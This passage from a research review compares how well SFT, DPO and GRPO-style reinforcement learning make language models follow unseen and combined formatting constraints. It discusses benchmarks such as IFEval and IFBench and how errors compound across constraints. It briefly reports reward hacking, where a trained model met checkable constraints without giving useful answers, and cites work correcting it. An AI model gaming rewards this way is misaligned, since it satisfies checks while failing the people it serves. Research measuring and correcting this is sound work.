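The maths results would carry over to constraints only if several conditions held, including a good supply of correct answers. About 29% of the answers in the GRPO run by Hou and colleagues were correct. Fully compliant answers were scarcer when Pyatkin and colleagues built their DPO data, especially for prompts with several constraints. Writing instructions to fit finished answers could reduce the shortage, because an answer that breaks one constraint can still serve as an example for the constraints it meets if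 the instruction leaves out the broken one. However, this would mainly produce constraints that models already meet without being told, and rarely an unusual one such as avoiding the letter "u".

Wrong answers would also have to be as harmless for constraints as they were in mathematics, which seems unlikely. A wrong solution to a maths problem can contain ten valid steps and one mistake, whereas a leaflet with commas, given as the example answer to a prompt that bans them, teaches the model to ignore the ban. A fairer comparison for constraints would therefore match the number of compliant answers and leave out the non-compliant ones.

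It is also unclear whether written-out reasoning would help as much as it did in the puzzles. It could help a model plan three sentences or count its keywords, but in the experiments by Ren and colleagues, all three models scored higher on IFEval after training on maths solutions without reasoning than on solutions with it. None of the maths solutions contained reasoning about constraints, so examples in which a model drafts, checks and corrects an answer might work better.

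Finally, the training data would need to vary in the right ways. In Sokoban, the new instructions only renamed four moves, and random words covered that change well. Users can invent constraints of any kind, so no list of templates covers them all. Varied examples may also fail to prepare a model for cases outside their range. In the card game, training on different face values up to 10 hardly helped with values above 10 until the examples included reasoning.

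To test this view directly, researchers would train a base model with GRPO on prompts with constraints and save every answer it samples. They would then train two fresh copies of the base model with SFT, one on compliant answers from the finished GRPO model and the other on compliant answers from an outside model. Each copy would get as many compliant answers per prompt as GRPO had found during training. The researchers would compare all three models on unseen templates using the transfer ratio. If the copy trained on the GRPO model's answers matched the GRPO model, the SFT loss would not be what limits generalisation. If the copy trained on the outside model's answers also matched it, developers could get the same benefit without running reinforcement learning.

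## The view that training can only strengthen what the model can already do

A fourth explanation of the failures is that training mostly makes a model do regularly what it could already do occasionally. On this view, a model that never meets eight constraints at once cannot learn to do so from its own attempts, whether developers use them for SFT, preference pairs or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on answers from a GRPO-trained model works only if GRPO found compliant answers. Answers from a stronger model avoid that problem, but a weak student may not be able to learn from them, as Ren and colleagues found with their 1.7-billion-parameter model.

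### When a group of answers teaches nothing

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes an advantage for each answer, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, give the standard formula:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

- Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i, and rᵢ is its reward.
- μ is the average reward in the group.
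- σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards in the group are spread.
- ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a group has four answers, and an answer earns a reward of 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. If one answer succeeds, the average reward μ is 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is 0.43. The successful answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, so training makes the successful answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about the prompt's constraints. The same happens when all four succeed, but then there is less to learn.

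With many constraints, groups without a single success can be very common. Take a prompt with eight constraints and a model that meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each constraint | Answers that meet all eight | Groups of 16 with at least one full success |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.07% | 1% |
| 60% | 1.7% | 24% |
| 80% | 17% | 95% |

On prompts with eight constraints, a model that meets each constraint 80% of the time is 256 times as likely to meet all eight as a model that meets each one 40% of the time. When both train on the same prompts with the same algorithm, the stronger model learns from almost every group of responses, while the weaker one learns nothing from 99 groups in 100, because no response in them meets every constraint. If the prompts had three constraints instead of eight, 65% of the weaker model's groups would contain a response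 that meets them all.

Real constraints are not independent. A short answer may meet several limits at once, while a minimum length makes it harder to avoid repeating words. The exact figures would therefore differ, but responses that meet every constraint would still become rare as more are added.

### Occasional successes before training

Peng and colleagues ran their pass@k test on the SFT version of *Tülu 3* and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. Scores were over 20 points higher with 64 attempts than with one. They took this gap as room for improvement through reinforcement learning, which they reasoned works by making successful answers more likely.

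After both models were trained with GRPO, their all-constraints rates under strict scoring rose from 68.4% to 84.5% for the *Tülu 3* model and from 59.9% to 75.6% for the other. Both gains are about 16 points and fit within the gap, as one would expect if training only made the models succeed more regularly at what they could already do occasionally. But this test can't rule out that the models learned something new.

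Measuring ability by success within 64 attempts can also overstate it, because a model that ignores a three-sentence limit will sometimes stop after three sentences by accident. Accidental success is far more likely on IFEval's prompts, which have at most three constraints, than on a prompt with eight.

### The dispute over new skills

The reasoning behind this test comes from a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current RLVR only sharpens existing ability. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths test,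 a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

A model given hundreds of attempts can guess the right number, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The base model had solved 25 of these and produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24. The trained model had also solved 25, with sound reasoning for 23.

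They also found that the trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as its own most typical answers, which suggests that the base model could have written them. However, they checked this on only two problems.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts does not add new ways of reasoning, but that imitating a stronger model can. In their tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned by SFT from a much stronger model's reasoning, solved more problems than its base model whether the models had few attempts or many.

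Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning can create new skills by combining old ones. To rule out skills left over from pre-training, they invented a task with 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or reversing the order of words. Each function had a meaningless name such as "func_16". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned every function separately by SFT. It then practised problems that apply two functions in a row, with a reward only for the correct final string. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in this second stage:

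| Second stage of training | Test problems with two functions | Test problems with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Accuracy on four-function problems also rose, from 1% to about 15%. The types of errors changed too. Before the second stage, more than half of the answers to three-function problems ignored that the functions were combined. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, none did, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

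The pass@k results depended on difficulty. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's advantage shrank with more attempts, as in the study by Yue and colleagues. On five-function problems, it grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier tests missed new skills because the models could already solve most of the problems, or because the training never required them to combine skills. The second reason could also explain why, in the maths study *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both.

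Later work supports parts of each position. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) trained versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or either way at random. Reinforcement learning on longer puzzles brought the version trained on both strategies to at least 95%, mostly by teaching it which strategy suited each puzzle. The versions trained on only one strategy levelled off at about 60% and 50%, and developed no new strategy.

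*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) found new strategies after training. After GRPO on a task of simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B could reach within 16 attempts compressed solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training. But *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved a model's skill at combining operations in programs without extending it.

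Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the newest attempt at a reconciliation in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen and Gemma models on maths problems and again found that pass@1024 usually fell on maths tests. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the Qwen base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

They also compared the strategies each model used in 16 answers to each of the same questions. The trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy missing from the base model's answers. This is weak evidence that training added new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers in 44% of cases.

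Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that pass@k can change without the model learning a new strategy. It rises when training makes a rare but valid strategy common, and falls when training suppresses the strategy that a problem requires. This weakens the pass@k evidence both for and against this view. For example, a strategy that occurs once in 100,000 answers would appear in only about 1% of tests with 1,024 attempts, so it would look new if training made it common.

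Most of these results fit a narrower claim than either side makes, which is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from, but these can come from easier problems than the ones the model eventually solves. In the string task, the starting model could already solve some two-function problems, and training on those helped it solve problems it had almost never solved before. If constraints work the same way, a model that sometimes meets two constraints at once could learn to meet more. This would not help a model that cannot follow one of the constraints at all.

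### Getting a signal from failed answers

Some developers discard groups in which all answers succeed or all fail, as Yuan and colleagues did. This keeps those groups from using up space in a training step, but the model still learns nothing from its hardest prompts. Other developers try to extract information from the failures.

The simplest fix is partial credit, in which the reward is the share of constraints an answer meets. In the example with a 40% chance per constraint, hardly any group of 16 answers would include one that meets every constraint, but some would meet two and others five, so GRPO could reinforce the better ones.

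A partial-credit reward doesn't show which constraint an answer broke. A Lisbon leaflet with a comma and one without the closing phrase both score 4 out of 5. The GRPO formula also magnifies small differences. If one answer meets four of eight constraints and three others meet three, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if one answer had met all eight and the others none.

*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the instruction to fit the answer. Suppose a leaflet meets every Lisbon constraint except the ban on commas. The method removes the ban from the prompt and adds the leaflet to the training data as a success for the shorter prompt. The leaflet also stays in the data as a failure for the original prompt. Training therefore makes the leaflet more likely when the prompt omits the ban and less likely when the prompt includes it, which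 links the failure to the ban.

The method samples six answers per prompt and relabels two that failed. Early in training, it favours failed answers whose wording the model was uncertain about, to encourage variety. Later, it gives more weight to those that met more constraints.

Zhang and colleagues compared this method with others on about 16,000 prompts, each with more than five constraints. A program checked the hard constraints and a language model judged the soft ones. The table gives all-constraints rates, with IFEval first and IFBench second:

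| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.2% / 23.8% | 72.6% / 26.2% | 83.4% / 29.9% |
| SFT on GPT-5's answers | 73.0% / 24.8% | 75.6% / 27.9% | 83.4% / 31.3% |
| DPO, GPT-5's answers preferred | 74.3% / 22.1% | 66.9% / 25.9% | 83.9% / 27.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, all or nothing | 77.6% / 25.3% | 76.2% / 31.1% | 85.0% / 34.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, partial credit | 79.1% / 26.6% | 77.3% / 31.6% | 85.8% / 36.9% |
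| Reinforcement learning, relabelling | 83.6% / 30.4% | 81.0% / 35.8% | 86.3% / 40.5% |

The all-or-nothing reward worked better than the sampling example might suggest. Even the 3-billion-parameter model improved, so it must have met every constraint often enough to learn from its successes. Partial credit added only 0.5 to 2.8 points. Relabelling added more in every case, although part of its advantage came from choosing which failures to relabel. With randomly chosen failures, the Llama model scored 79.9% on IFEval, barely above partial credit.

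On both tests, the three reinforcement learning methods, which train the model on its own attempts, also beat SFT on answers from GPT-5, a stronger model. But the comparison may be unfair to SFT, because reinforcement learning used several answers per prompt, and Hou and colleagues found that the number of answers matters.

Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues keep partial credit and change how GRPO uses it. MDP-GRPO makes three main changes:

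- **More varied answers.** The model samples some answers cautiously and others more randomly, so a group is less likely to receive identical rewards.
- **A fixed standard.** A second advantage compares each answer with a score of one half, whatever the rest of the group did. Its formula is δᵢ = 2√C · (rᵢ − 0.5), where C is the number of constraints. With eight constraints, an answer that meets all of them gets +2.83 and one that meets none gets −2.83.
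- **Limited updates.** A cap keeps either advantage from becoming too large, and negative advantages count for more than positive ones.

The final advantage is 80% group comparison and 20% fixed standard. A group with equal rewards now produces an update unless every answer meets exactly half the constraints. But if all the answers meet three of eight constraints, the update makes them all less likely without indicating what a better answer would be.

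The team trained two small models on 3,000 prompts with one to six constraints. These are the all-constraints rates with eight answers per group:

| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | MDP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, IFEval | 45.1% | 62.4% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, the team's own test | 18.8% | 29.0% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, FollowBench | 52.9% | 53.2% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | 46.8% | 58.5% | 59.8% |
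| Llama 3.2 3B, the team's own test | 20.8% | 24.8% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, FollowBench | 59.8% | 58.9% | 59.1% |

On IFEval and the team's own test, ordinary GRPO with partial credit produced most of the improvement. The team's changes to GRPO added up to about four points for Gemma but made little difference to Llama, which gained two prompts out of 500 on the team's test. Versions with only some of the changes often did better than the full method. The changes helped more on difficult prompts. With five constraints, a version without the varied sampling succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with about 12% for ordinary GRPO.

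Training brought large gains on format, punctuation and length, but only small ones on constraints that depend on knowledge, such as answering in a particular language. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues conclude that the rewards used in training are better at correcting careless violations than at adding knowledge, as expected if training can only strengthen what the model can already do.

The pass@k results from Zhang and colleagues fit that view less well. After training with relabelling, Qwen3-4B stayed ahead of the original model as the number of attempts grew, whereas in mathematics the original model had caught up. Relabelling still depends on what the model can already do. If none of its responses avoid the letter "u", that constraint disappears from every relabelled instruction, and training never includes an example of how to meet it.

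## Does training carry over to constraints the model has not seen?

One way to find out is to test the same model after each stage of ordinary training. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with the 8-billion-parameter *Tülu 3* model, using IFEval for familiar constraints and IFBench for unseen ones:

| Training so far | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8% | 20.7% |
| SFT and DPO | 81.1% | 25.5% |
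| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 82.4% | 28.9% |

After SFT, the IFEval and IFBench scores were already 52 points apart. DPO and RLVR then added 9.6 points on IFEval and 8.2 on IFBench, so most of the gain carried over when measured in points. Much less carried over when measured as a share of failures removed, since the two stages eliminated 35% of the model's failures on IFEval and only 10% on IFBench. The two measures give different results because the scores started at such different levels, so we can't tell from the table how much of the benefit transferred.

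These figures also can't show how much SFT itself contributed. The base model has no chat template, so the team could not test it.

### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

To compare methods rather than stages, Pyatkin and colleagues trained the model with DPO and with GRPO on the same prompts. For DPO they used the 31,751 pairs that they had built from five other models' answers. For GRPO, the same checking programs scored the model's own answers. Each method started once from the SFT model and once from the model that had also completed *Tülu 3*'s DPO stage:

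| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 72.8% | 20.7% |
| SFT | DPO | 76.9% | 25.2% |
| SFT | GRPO | 85.8% | 28.6% |
| SFT and DPO | None | 81.1% | 25.5% |
| SFT and DPO | DPO | 79.7% | 29.3% |
| SFT and DPO | GRPO | 89.7% | 30.6% |

GRPO beat DPO in all four comparisons, and the team concluded that it was consistently better on both tests. It led by 8.9 and 10.0 points on IFEval, and by 3.4 and 1.3 points on IFBench, or about ten and four prompts out of 300.

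Leads as small as those on IFBench could easily be chance. If a model's true success rate is p, its score on n prompts has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For p = 0.3 and n = 300, the standard error is about 2.6 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, about 3.7 points. Both IFBench leads are smaller than that. For the larger lead, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost 4 points in DPO's favour to more than 10 in GRPO's. IFEval has 541 prompts and the scores are higher, so the standard error of a difference is about 2.3 points. GRPO's leads there are roughly four times that.

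This calculation treats the prompts as independent. Because both models answered the same prompts, the comparison is probably somewhat more precise than the formula implies. But the 300 prompts share 58 templates, so they are weaker evidence about unseen constraints in general than 300 unrelated prompts would be. A second training run could also give different scores. Even without these complications, a test would need about 1,400 prompts for a 3.4-point lead to reach twice its standard error.

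Other results make it plausible that reinforcement learning has a small real advantage over DPO. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward beat DPO on IFBench by 3 to 6 points for all three models. The preferred answers for DPO came from another model in those experiments too.

The source of the answers used for training may matter more than the algorithm. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the data that Pyatkin's team had released, but built the DPO pairs from the model's own answers. An answer counted as better than another if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more. Before training, the model met every constraint on 27.1% of test prompts. Averaged over three training runs, DPO raised this to 61.0%, compared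 with 56.4% for GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward and 57.1% for GRPO with partial credit. On a second dataset, MulDimIF, DPO and GRPO were about equal.

The test prompts in this experiment were new, but they used the same 54 templates as the training prompts, so the result applies only to familiar constraints. Still, it suggests that GRPO's lead of nine or ten points in the IFEval scores above may come from training on the model's own answers, which DPO can also do.

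### Why the full recipe did much better

Pyatkin and colleagues' full recipe raised the same DPO-trained model from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. GRPO in the controlled comparison raised it to only 30.6%. Both runs used GRPO, so the algorithm can't explain the 14-point difference, which is more than three times its standard error.

The prompts are the most likely cause. Most of the team's experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, about two to three times as many as the controlled comparison. The controlled comparison also left out the hardest prompts, because a prompt could only yield a DPO pair if at least one of the five models had met all its constraints. GRPO was trained on the same easier set. The team did not test the number of prompts and their difficulty separately, and the length of training may also have differed.

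This favours the view that training data set the limit, since changing the data had a much larger effect than changing the method. Defenders of RLVR can fairly claim a practical advantage, as the harder prompts were usable only because RLVR needs no finished answers. But this advantage affects which prompts a method can use, not how much a model learns from each one.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) replicated the large gain on unseen templates. They ran GRPO on the released set of 95,373 prompts with *Tülu 3* and two Qwen3 models, using each Qwen3 model both with and without written-out reasoning. The average IFBench score across the five settings rose from 27.0% to 44.9%.

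Skipping SFT and preference learning altogether produced even higher scores on unseen constraints. *Tülu 3* is built on the base model Llama 3.1 8B, and Pyatkin and colleagues also applied GRPO directly to that base model and two others:

| Model family | IFEval, from base | IFEval, after earlier fine-tuning | IFBench, from base | IFBench, after earlier fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2% | 92.2% | 54.1% | 44.6% |
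| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8% | 89.1% | 53.7% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4% | 74.5% | 46.6% | 44.6% |

In every family, the model trained from the base did worse on familiar constraints and better on unseen ones. The team attributes the better generalisation to a prompt format that made the base models reason before answering. Because the other models did not receive this format, the result does not establish that SFT and preference learning had narrowed their skills. An experiment that gave both kinds of model the same format would separate the two possible causes. The IFBench scores may also overstate how well the base models generalise, because the trained Qwen base model scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, which suggests that it often met constraints without giving a useful answer.

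### How new the unseen constraints were

The full recipe combined IFEval's 25 templates with 29 new ones written for training. None of the 29 was supposed to appear in IFBench, but several have close relatives there:

| Training template | IFBench template |
|---|---|
| Use a given keyword as word m of sentence n | The same |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
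| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes |
| No adjacent words may start with consecutive letters of the alphabet | No adjacent words may start with the same letter |

The first pair is the same constraint in almost the same words. The others require some adaptation, but much less than would be needed for a constraint such as using only words with a prime number of letters.

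Scores by category show whether the gain went beyond these relatives:

| IFBench category | Before the full recipe | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| Format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| Words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| Sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |

The words category improved most, and it contains many of the near-matches. By a strict count, five of its 13 templates closely resemble a training template. If each template had the same number of prompts, going from zero to a perfect score on those five would raise the category's score by 38 points. The category gained 41 points, and the model is unlikely to have reached a perfect score on any template, so it must also have improved on less similar ones.

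The counting category improved least, even though several training templates require counting words or letters. In IFBench, the model must count other things, such as pronouns, conjunctions and people's names. Practice counting one kind of item may help little with another, or the model may have had less room to improve because its counting score started higher.

### New values, missing categories and more templates

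In three smaller experiments, Pyatkin and colleagues changed the training constraints but kept the test the same, which avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. All three experiments applied GRPO to the *Tülu 3* model after its DPO stage.

**New values.** One version of the training data used the same range of values as IFEval, one used a wider range that included it, and one used a range that did not overlap with it. For "at most N sentences", N ranged from 20 to 40 in the non-overlapping training data and from 1 to 20 in the test. Models trained on the non-overlapping range consistently scored lower than the others, so the skill did not carry over fully even to new numbers in a familiar template. The wider range worked about as well as the test range, and often better.

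Part of the loss may come from training on some limits that are too loose to affect the answer. Many ordinary answers have fewer than 20 sentences, so a limit anywhere from 20 to 40 often requires no change. Training on such limits rewards the model for answers it would have written anyway, whereas a limit of three sentences forces it to be brief. The result therefore shows that training needs to include limits tight enough to change the answer, as well as limits close to those in the test.

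The team also removed one category of IFEval constraints at a time from training. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most. The model still scored about 89.7% when the team removed either letter-case or format constraints.

Before this training, the model already met 94.2% of format constraints, so it had little left to learn about format and leaving that category out made little difference. This result therefore does not show that skill with format carries over from other constraints. The model met only 68.6% of length constraints, which left far more room for improvement, and training on the remaining categories did not make up for leaving length out. That is evidence against broad transfer between categories, at least for length.

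In the last experiment, every run included the 29 new training templates plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, as expected, since the test uses those templates. IFBench scores depended much less on how many IFEval templates the model had seen.

The team concludes that a larger and more varied set of constraints helps generalisation. This experiment gives that conclusion limited support, because going from 34 templates to 54 made little difference to performance on unseen constraints. IFEval's templates may be too simple to help on IFBench, or the first 34 templates may already provide most of the benefit. Runs with 5, 10 or 20 of the new templates and none of IFEval's would help distinguish these explanations.

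### From hard constraints to soft ones

A program can check every constraint in the experiments on IFBench. Training on such constraints transfers poorly to broader instructions. Yoon and colleagues also tested their models on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, which cover soft constraints and answer quality. Across nine measures and five model settings, GRPO with program checks beat the untrained model in only 14 of 45 comparisons. For the *Tülu 3* model, the share of FollowBench instructions with every constraint met fell from 65.3% to 58.9%. Format on ComplexBench, the measure closest to the training constraints, improved in four of the five settings.

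Training worked better with a modified reward that added a small bonus for answers that also looked plausible as replies to the request without its constraints, and gave no reward to answers that looked suspiciously predictable. The trained models then beat the untrained ones in 40 of 45 comparisons, but the average IFBench score rose only to 34.6%. The training that produced the highest score on unseen hard constraints was therefore not the training that transferred best to other instructions.

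Peng and colleagues used their VERIF method to train models with GRPO on about 22,000 English instructions, each in a single message. Rewards came from programs that checked length, format and keywords, and from the language model QwQ-32B, which judged content and style. The trained models also improved on most of the IFEval constraint types missing from the training data, though less than on the types it covered.

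The tests in the table below go beyond the training data in language, setting or kind of constraint. All the models start from the SFT version of *Tülu 3*, and the last column shows the finished *Tülu 3*, which went through DPO and RLVR on other data:

| Test | What it adds | SFT model | With VERIF | Finished *Tülu 3* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-IF, first turn | Other languages | 67.3% | 79.4% | 82.1% |
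| Multi-IF, third turn | Other languages and earlier messages | 40.3% | 54.0% | 51.2% |
| SysBench | Instructions in a system prompt | 33.2% | 54.7% | 48.9% |
| FollowBench | More kinds of constraint | 62.0% | 68.6% | 70.3% |
| CFBench | More kinds of constraint | 63.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% |

VERIF produced large gains, especially on system prompts. The ordinary pipeline produced gains of similar size from the same starting model and was ahead on two of the five tests, but it used about 271,000 preference pairs, far more data than VERIF. The comparison can't show which method generalises better, because the prompts, the amount of data and the judges all differed.

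In one variant, the team rewarded only the constraints that programs could check, and the CFBench score fell to 59%, below its level before training. Soft constraints still made up more than three quarters of the constraints in the training prompts, but the model no longer received any reward for meeting them and may have learned to neglect them.

### From single messages to conversations

Mehta and colleagues found that training on a much smaller set carried over to conversations. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 single-message tasks from the companion set to ComplexConstraints, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts. GPT-5 mini judged every criterion, and the reward was the share that the answer met. On tasks held out from the same set, the average share of criteria met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost the score of a Qwen3 model about 60 times as large without this training.

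They then used two outside benchmarks, both of which include conversations. The figures are shares of tasks passed:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, single messages | 34.1% | 40.1% |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 22.5% | 34.9% |
| AdvancedIF, earlier instructions | 28.8% | 35.9% |
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge, remembering instructions | 23.6% | 45.7% |
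| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1% | 51.2% |

MultiChallenge is better evidence than AdvancedIF, because Surge AI had supplied the experts for AdvancedIF. The largest gain was in remembering instructions over several turns, which the model was not trained to do. Mehta's team suggests that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they come in one message or build up over a conversation. They did not test this, and the results come from a single training run. Practice in reasoning carefully about any long task might also have helped.

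In the IFBench experiments, training on single messages carried over to rewriting tasks better than the reverse. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct either on single messages or on conversations that end with a request to rewrite an answer. On the rewriting version of IFBench, the model trained on single messages scored 71.7%, slightly higher than the 68.6% for the model trained on conversations. On single messages, the model trained on conversations scored only 34.7%, compared with 45.9% for the model trained on single messages. Rewriting a finished answer may be easier to learn because the model already has the content.

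### Which results can compare the methods

Most of these experiments show that reinforcement learning can improve performance on something new. To show that SFT or DPO would have done worse, they would also need to train a copy of the model with that method on the same prompts:

| Experiment | What was new in the test | SFT on the same prompts? | DPO on the same prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyatkin and colleagues, controlled comparison | Templates | No | Yes, with other models' answers |
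| Pyatkin and colleagues, full recipe and smaller experiments | Templates, values, categories, settings | No | No |
| Yamashita and colleagues | Prompts only | No | Yes, with the model's own answers |
| Yoon and colleagues | Templates and soft constraints | No | No |
| Peng and colleagues | Languages, settings and constraint types | No | No |
| Mehta and colleagues | Tasks and settings | No | No |

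*Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT with reinforcement learning only on tests close to the training data. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reinforcement learning raised the CFBench score from 47% to 52%, while SFT lowered it to 43%. On five benchmarks less similar to the training data, the paper compares the reinforcement-learning model only with the original. Reinforcement learning added 2.6 points on ComplexBench and 0.4 on MultiChallenge, but there is no way to tell how SFT would have done.

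Kim and colleagues partly fill this gap by finding that both SFT and DPO improved performance on templates absent from the training data. However, they did not run reinforcement learning for comparison.

SFT alone can reach much higher scores on IFBench than these small models did. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an open recipe that fine-tunes GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter model, on nine million examples from public datasets. Before any reinforcement learning, the model met every constraint on 57.8% of IFBench prompts. The vendor's finished version of the same base model, which had gone through reinforcement learning, scored 33.6%.

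Rufus-Air's training data may have included some of the IFBench constraints. The team removed 130 training examples that overlapped heavily with IFBench prompts, but its filter matched shared phrases and would usually miss a new request built on the same template. Other models, including some trained with reinforcement learning, had also written many of the example answers, so SFT may have passed on skills that reinforcement learning had produced. Later reinforcement learning on instructions still raised the IFBench score from 63.8% to 77.8%, so even this much SFT had left room for improvement.

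## Does skill with single constraints carry over to combinations?

A model can do well on every constraint separately and still fail most prompts that combine them. In the Lisbon leaflet, the constraints concern mostly separate features of the text, such as its length and its commas, but the model has to satisfy them all in one answer. Other prompts are harder because their constraints depend on one another. If a leaflet should mention the trams for families and the bars for everyone else, the model must first work out which requirement applies. Occasional errors on individual constraints may be enough to explain failures on prompts like the Lisbon one, so this section first calculates how those errors add up.

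### How small error rates add up

If a model meets each of k constraints with probability p, and its failures are independent, it meets all of them with probability pᵏ:

| Each constraint met | 2 constraints | 5 constraints | 8 constraints | 12 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 92% | 89% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 43% | 28% |

If constraints fail independently, a model that is 95% reliable on each one fails about a third of prompts with eight constraints. To succeed on 90% of those prompts, it would need to be about 98.7% reliable on each constraint (0.9^(1/8)).

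By the same arithmetic, a small gain on each constraint produces a much larger gain on combinations. Raising the per-constraint rate from 90% to 95% lifts the eight-constraint rate from 43% to 66%, even if the model has learned nothing about combining constraints. When Kim and colleagues trained a model with DPO, its success on prompts with six constraints doubled from 7% to about 14%. If failures are independent, a rise from 64% to 72% on each constraint would produce the same result.

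A better test of carry-over is to use the model's success rate on prompts with one constraint to predict its success rate on prompts with several. If the skill carries over completely, the prediction should match the result.

### From one constraint to twelve

Vasileva (2026) collected the data for such a test in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. She gave 15 finished models short writing tasks with one to twelve constraints, drawn from 36 types that a program can check. For example, a model might have to write an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without a certain letter and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A filter removed combinations that it detected as impossible.

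On prompts with one constraint, the models succeeded 71% of the time on average. The per-constraint rate then fell steadily, following this formula:

per-constraint rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each added constraint thus reduced the rate for every constraint to about 92% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 points. The all-constraints rate fell much faster, by roughly 31% with each added constraint. The curve has no sudden break, although she calls this decline a phase transition.

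Even the best model's skill with single constraints did not carry over completely to combinations. GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of constraints given alone. At that rate, it would meet all seven constraints on 89% of seven-constraint prompts, but it did so on fewer than half. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

Compliance fell most for constraints that require the model to keep track of the whole text. Models wrote the requested number of paragraphs almost every time when that was the only constraint, but 40% of the time across all prompts. Compliance with a ban on one particular word fell from 98% to 90%.

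Part of the paragraph result may come from the checker. An audit found that the sentence splitter had treated tables and lists as prose, and these are more common in prompts with many constraints. Vasileva corrected this for six constraint types, but her list of corrections does not include paragraph or sentence counts.

### Why 41% and 5.7% can both be right

On prompts with eight constraints, the models met 41% of individual constraints and met all eight on 5.7% of prompts. That is about 70 times the 0.08% (0.41⁸) expected if each constraint independently had a 41% chance of being met.

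Differences between models explain some of the excess. Suppose one model meets each constraint 80% of the time and another 2%, for an average of 41%. The better model meets all eight on 16.8% of prompts and the worse one almost never does, so they average 8.4%. The average of several eighth powers is never smaller than the eighth power of the average, and the gap grows as the models differ more.

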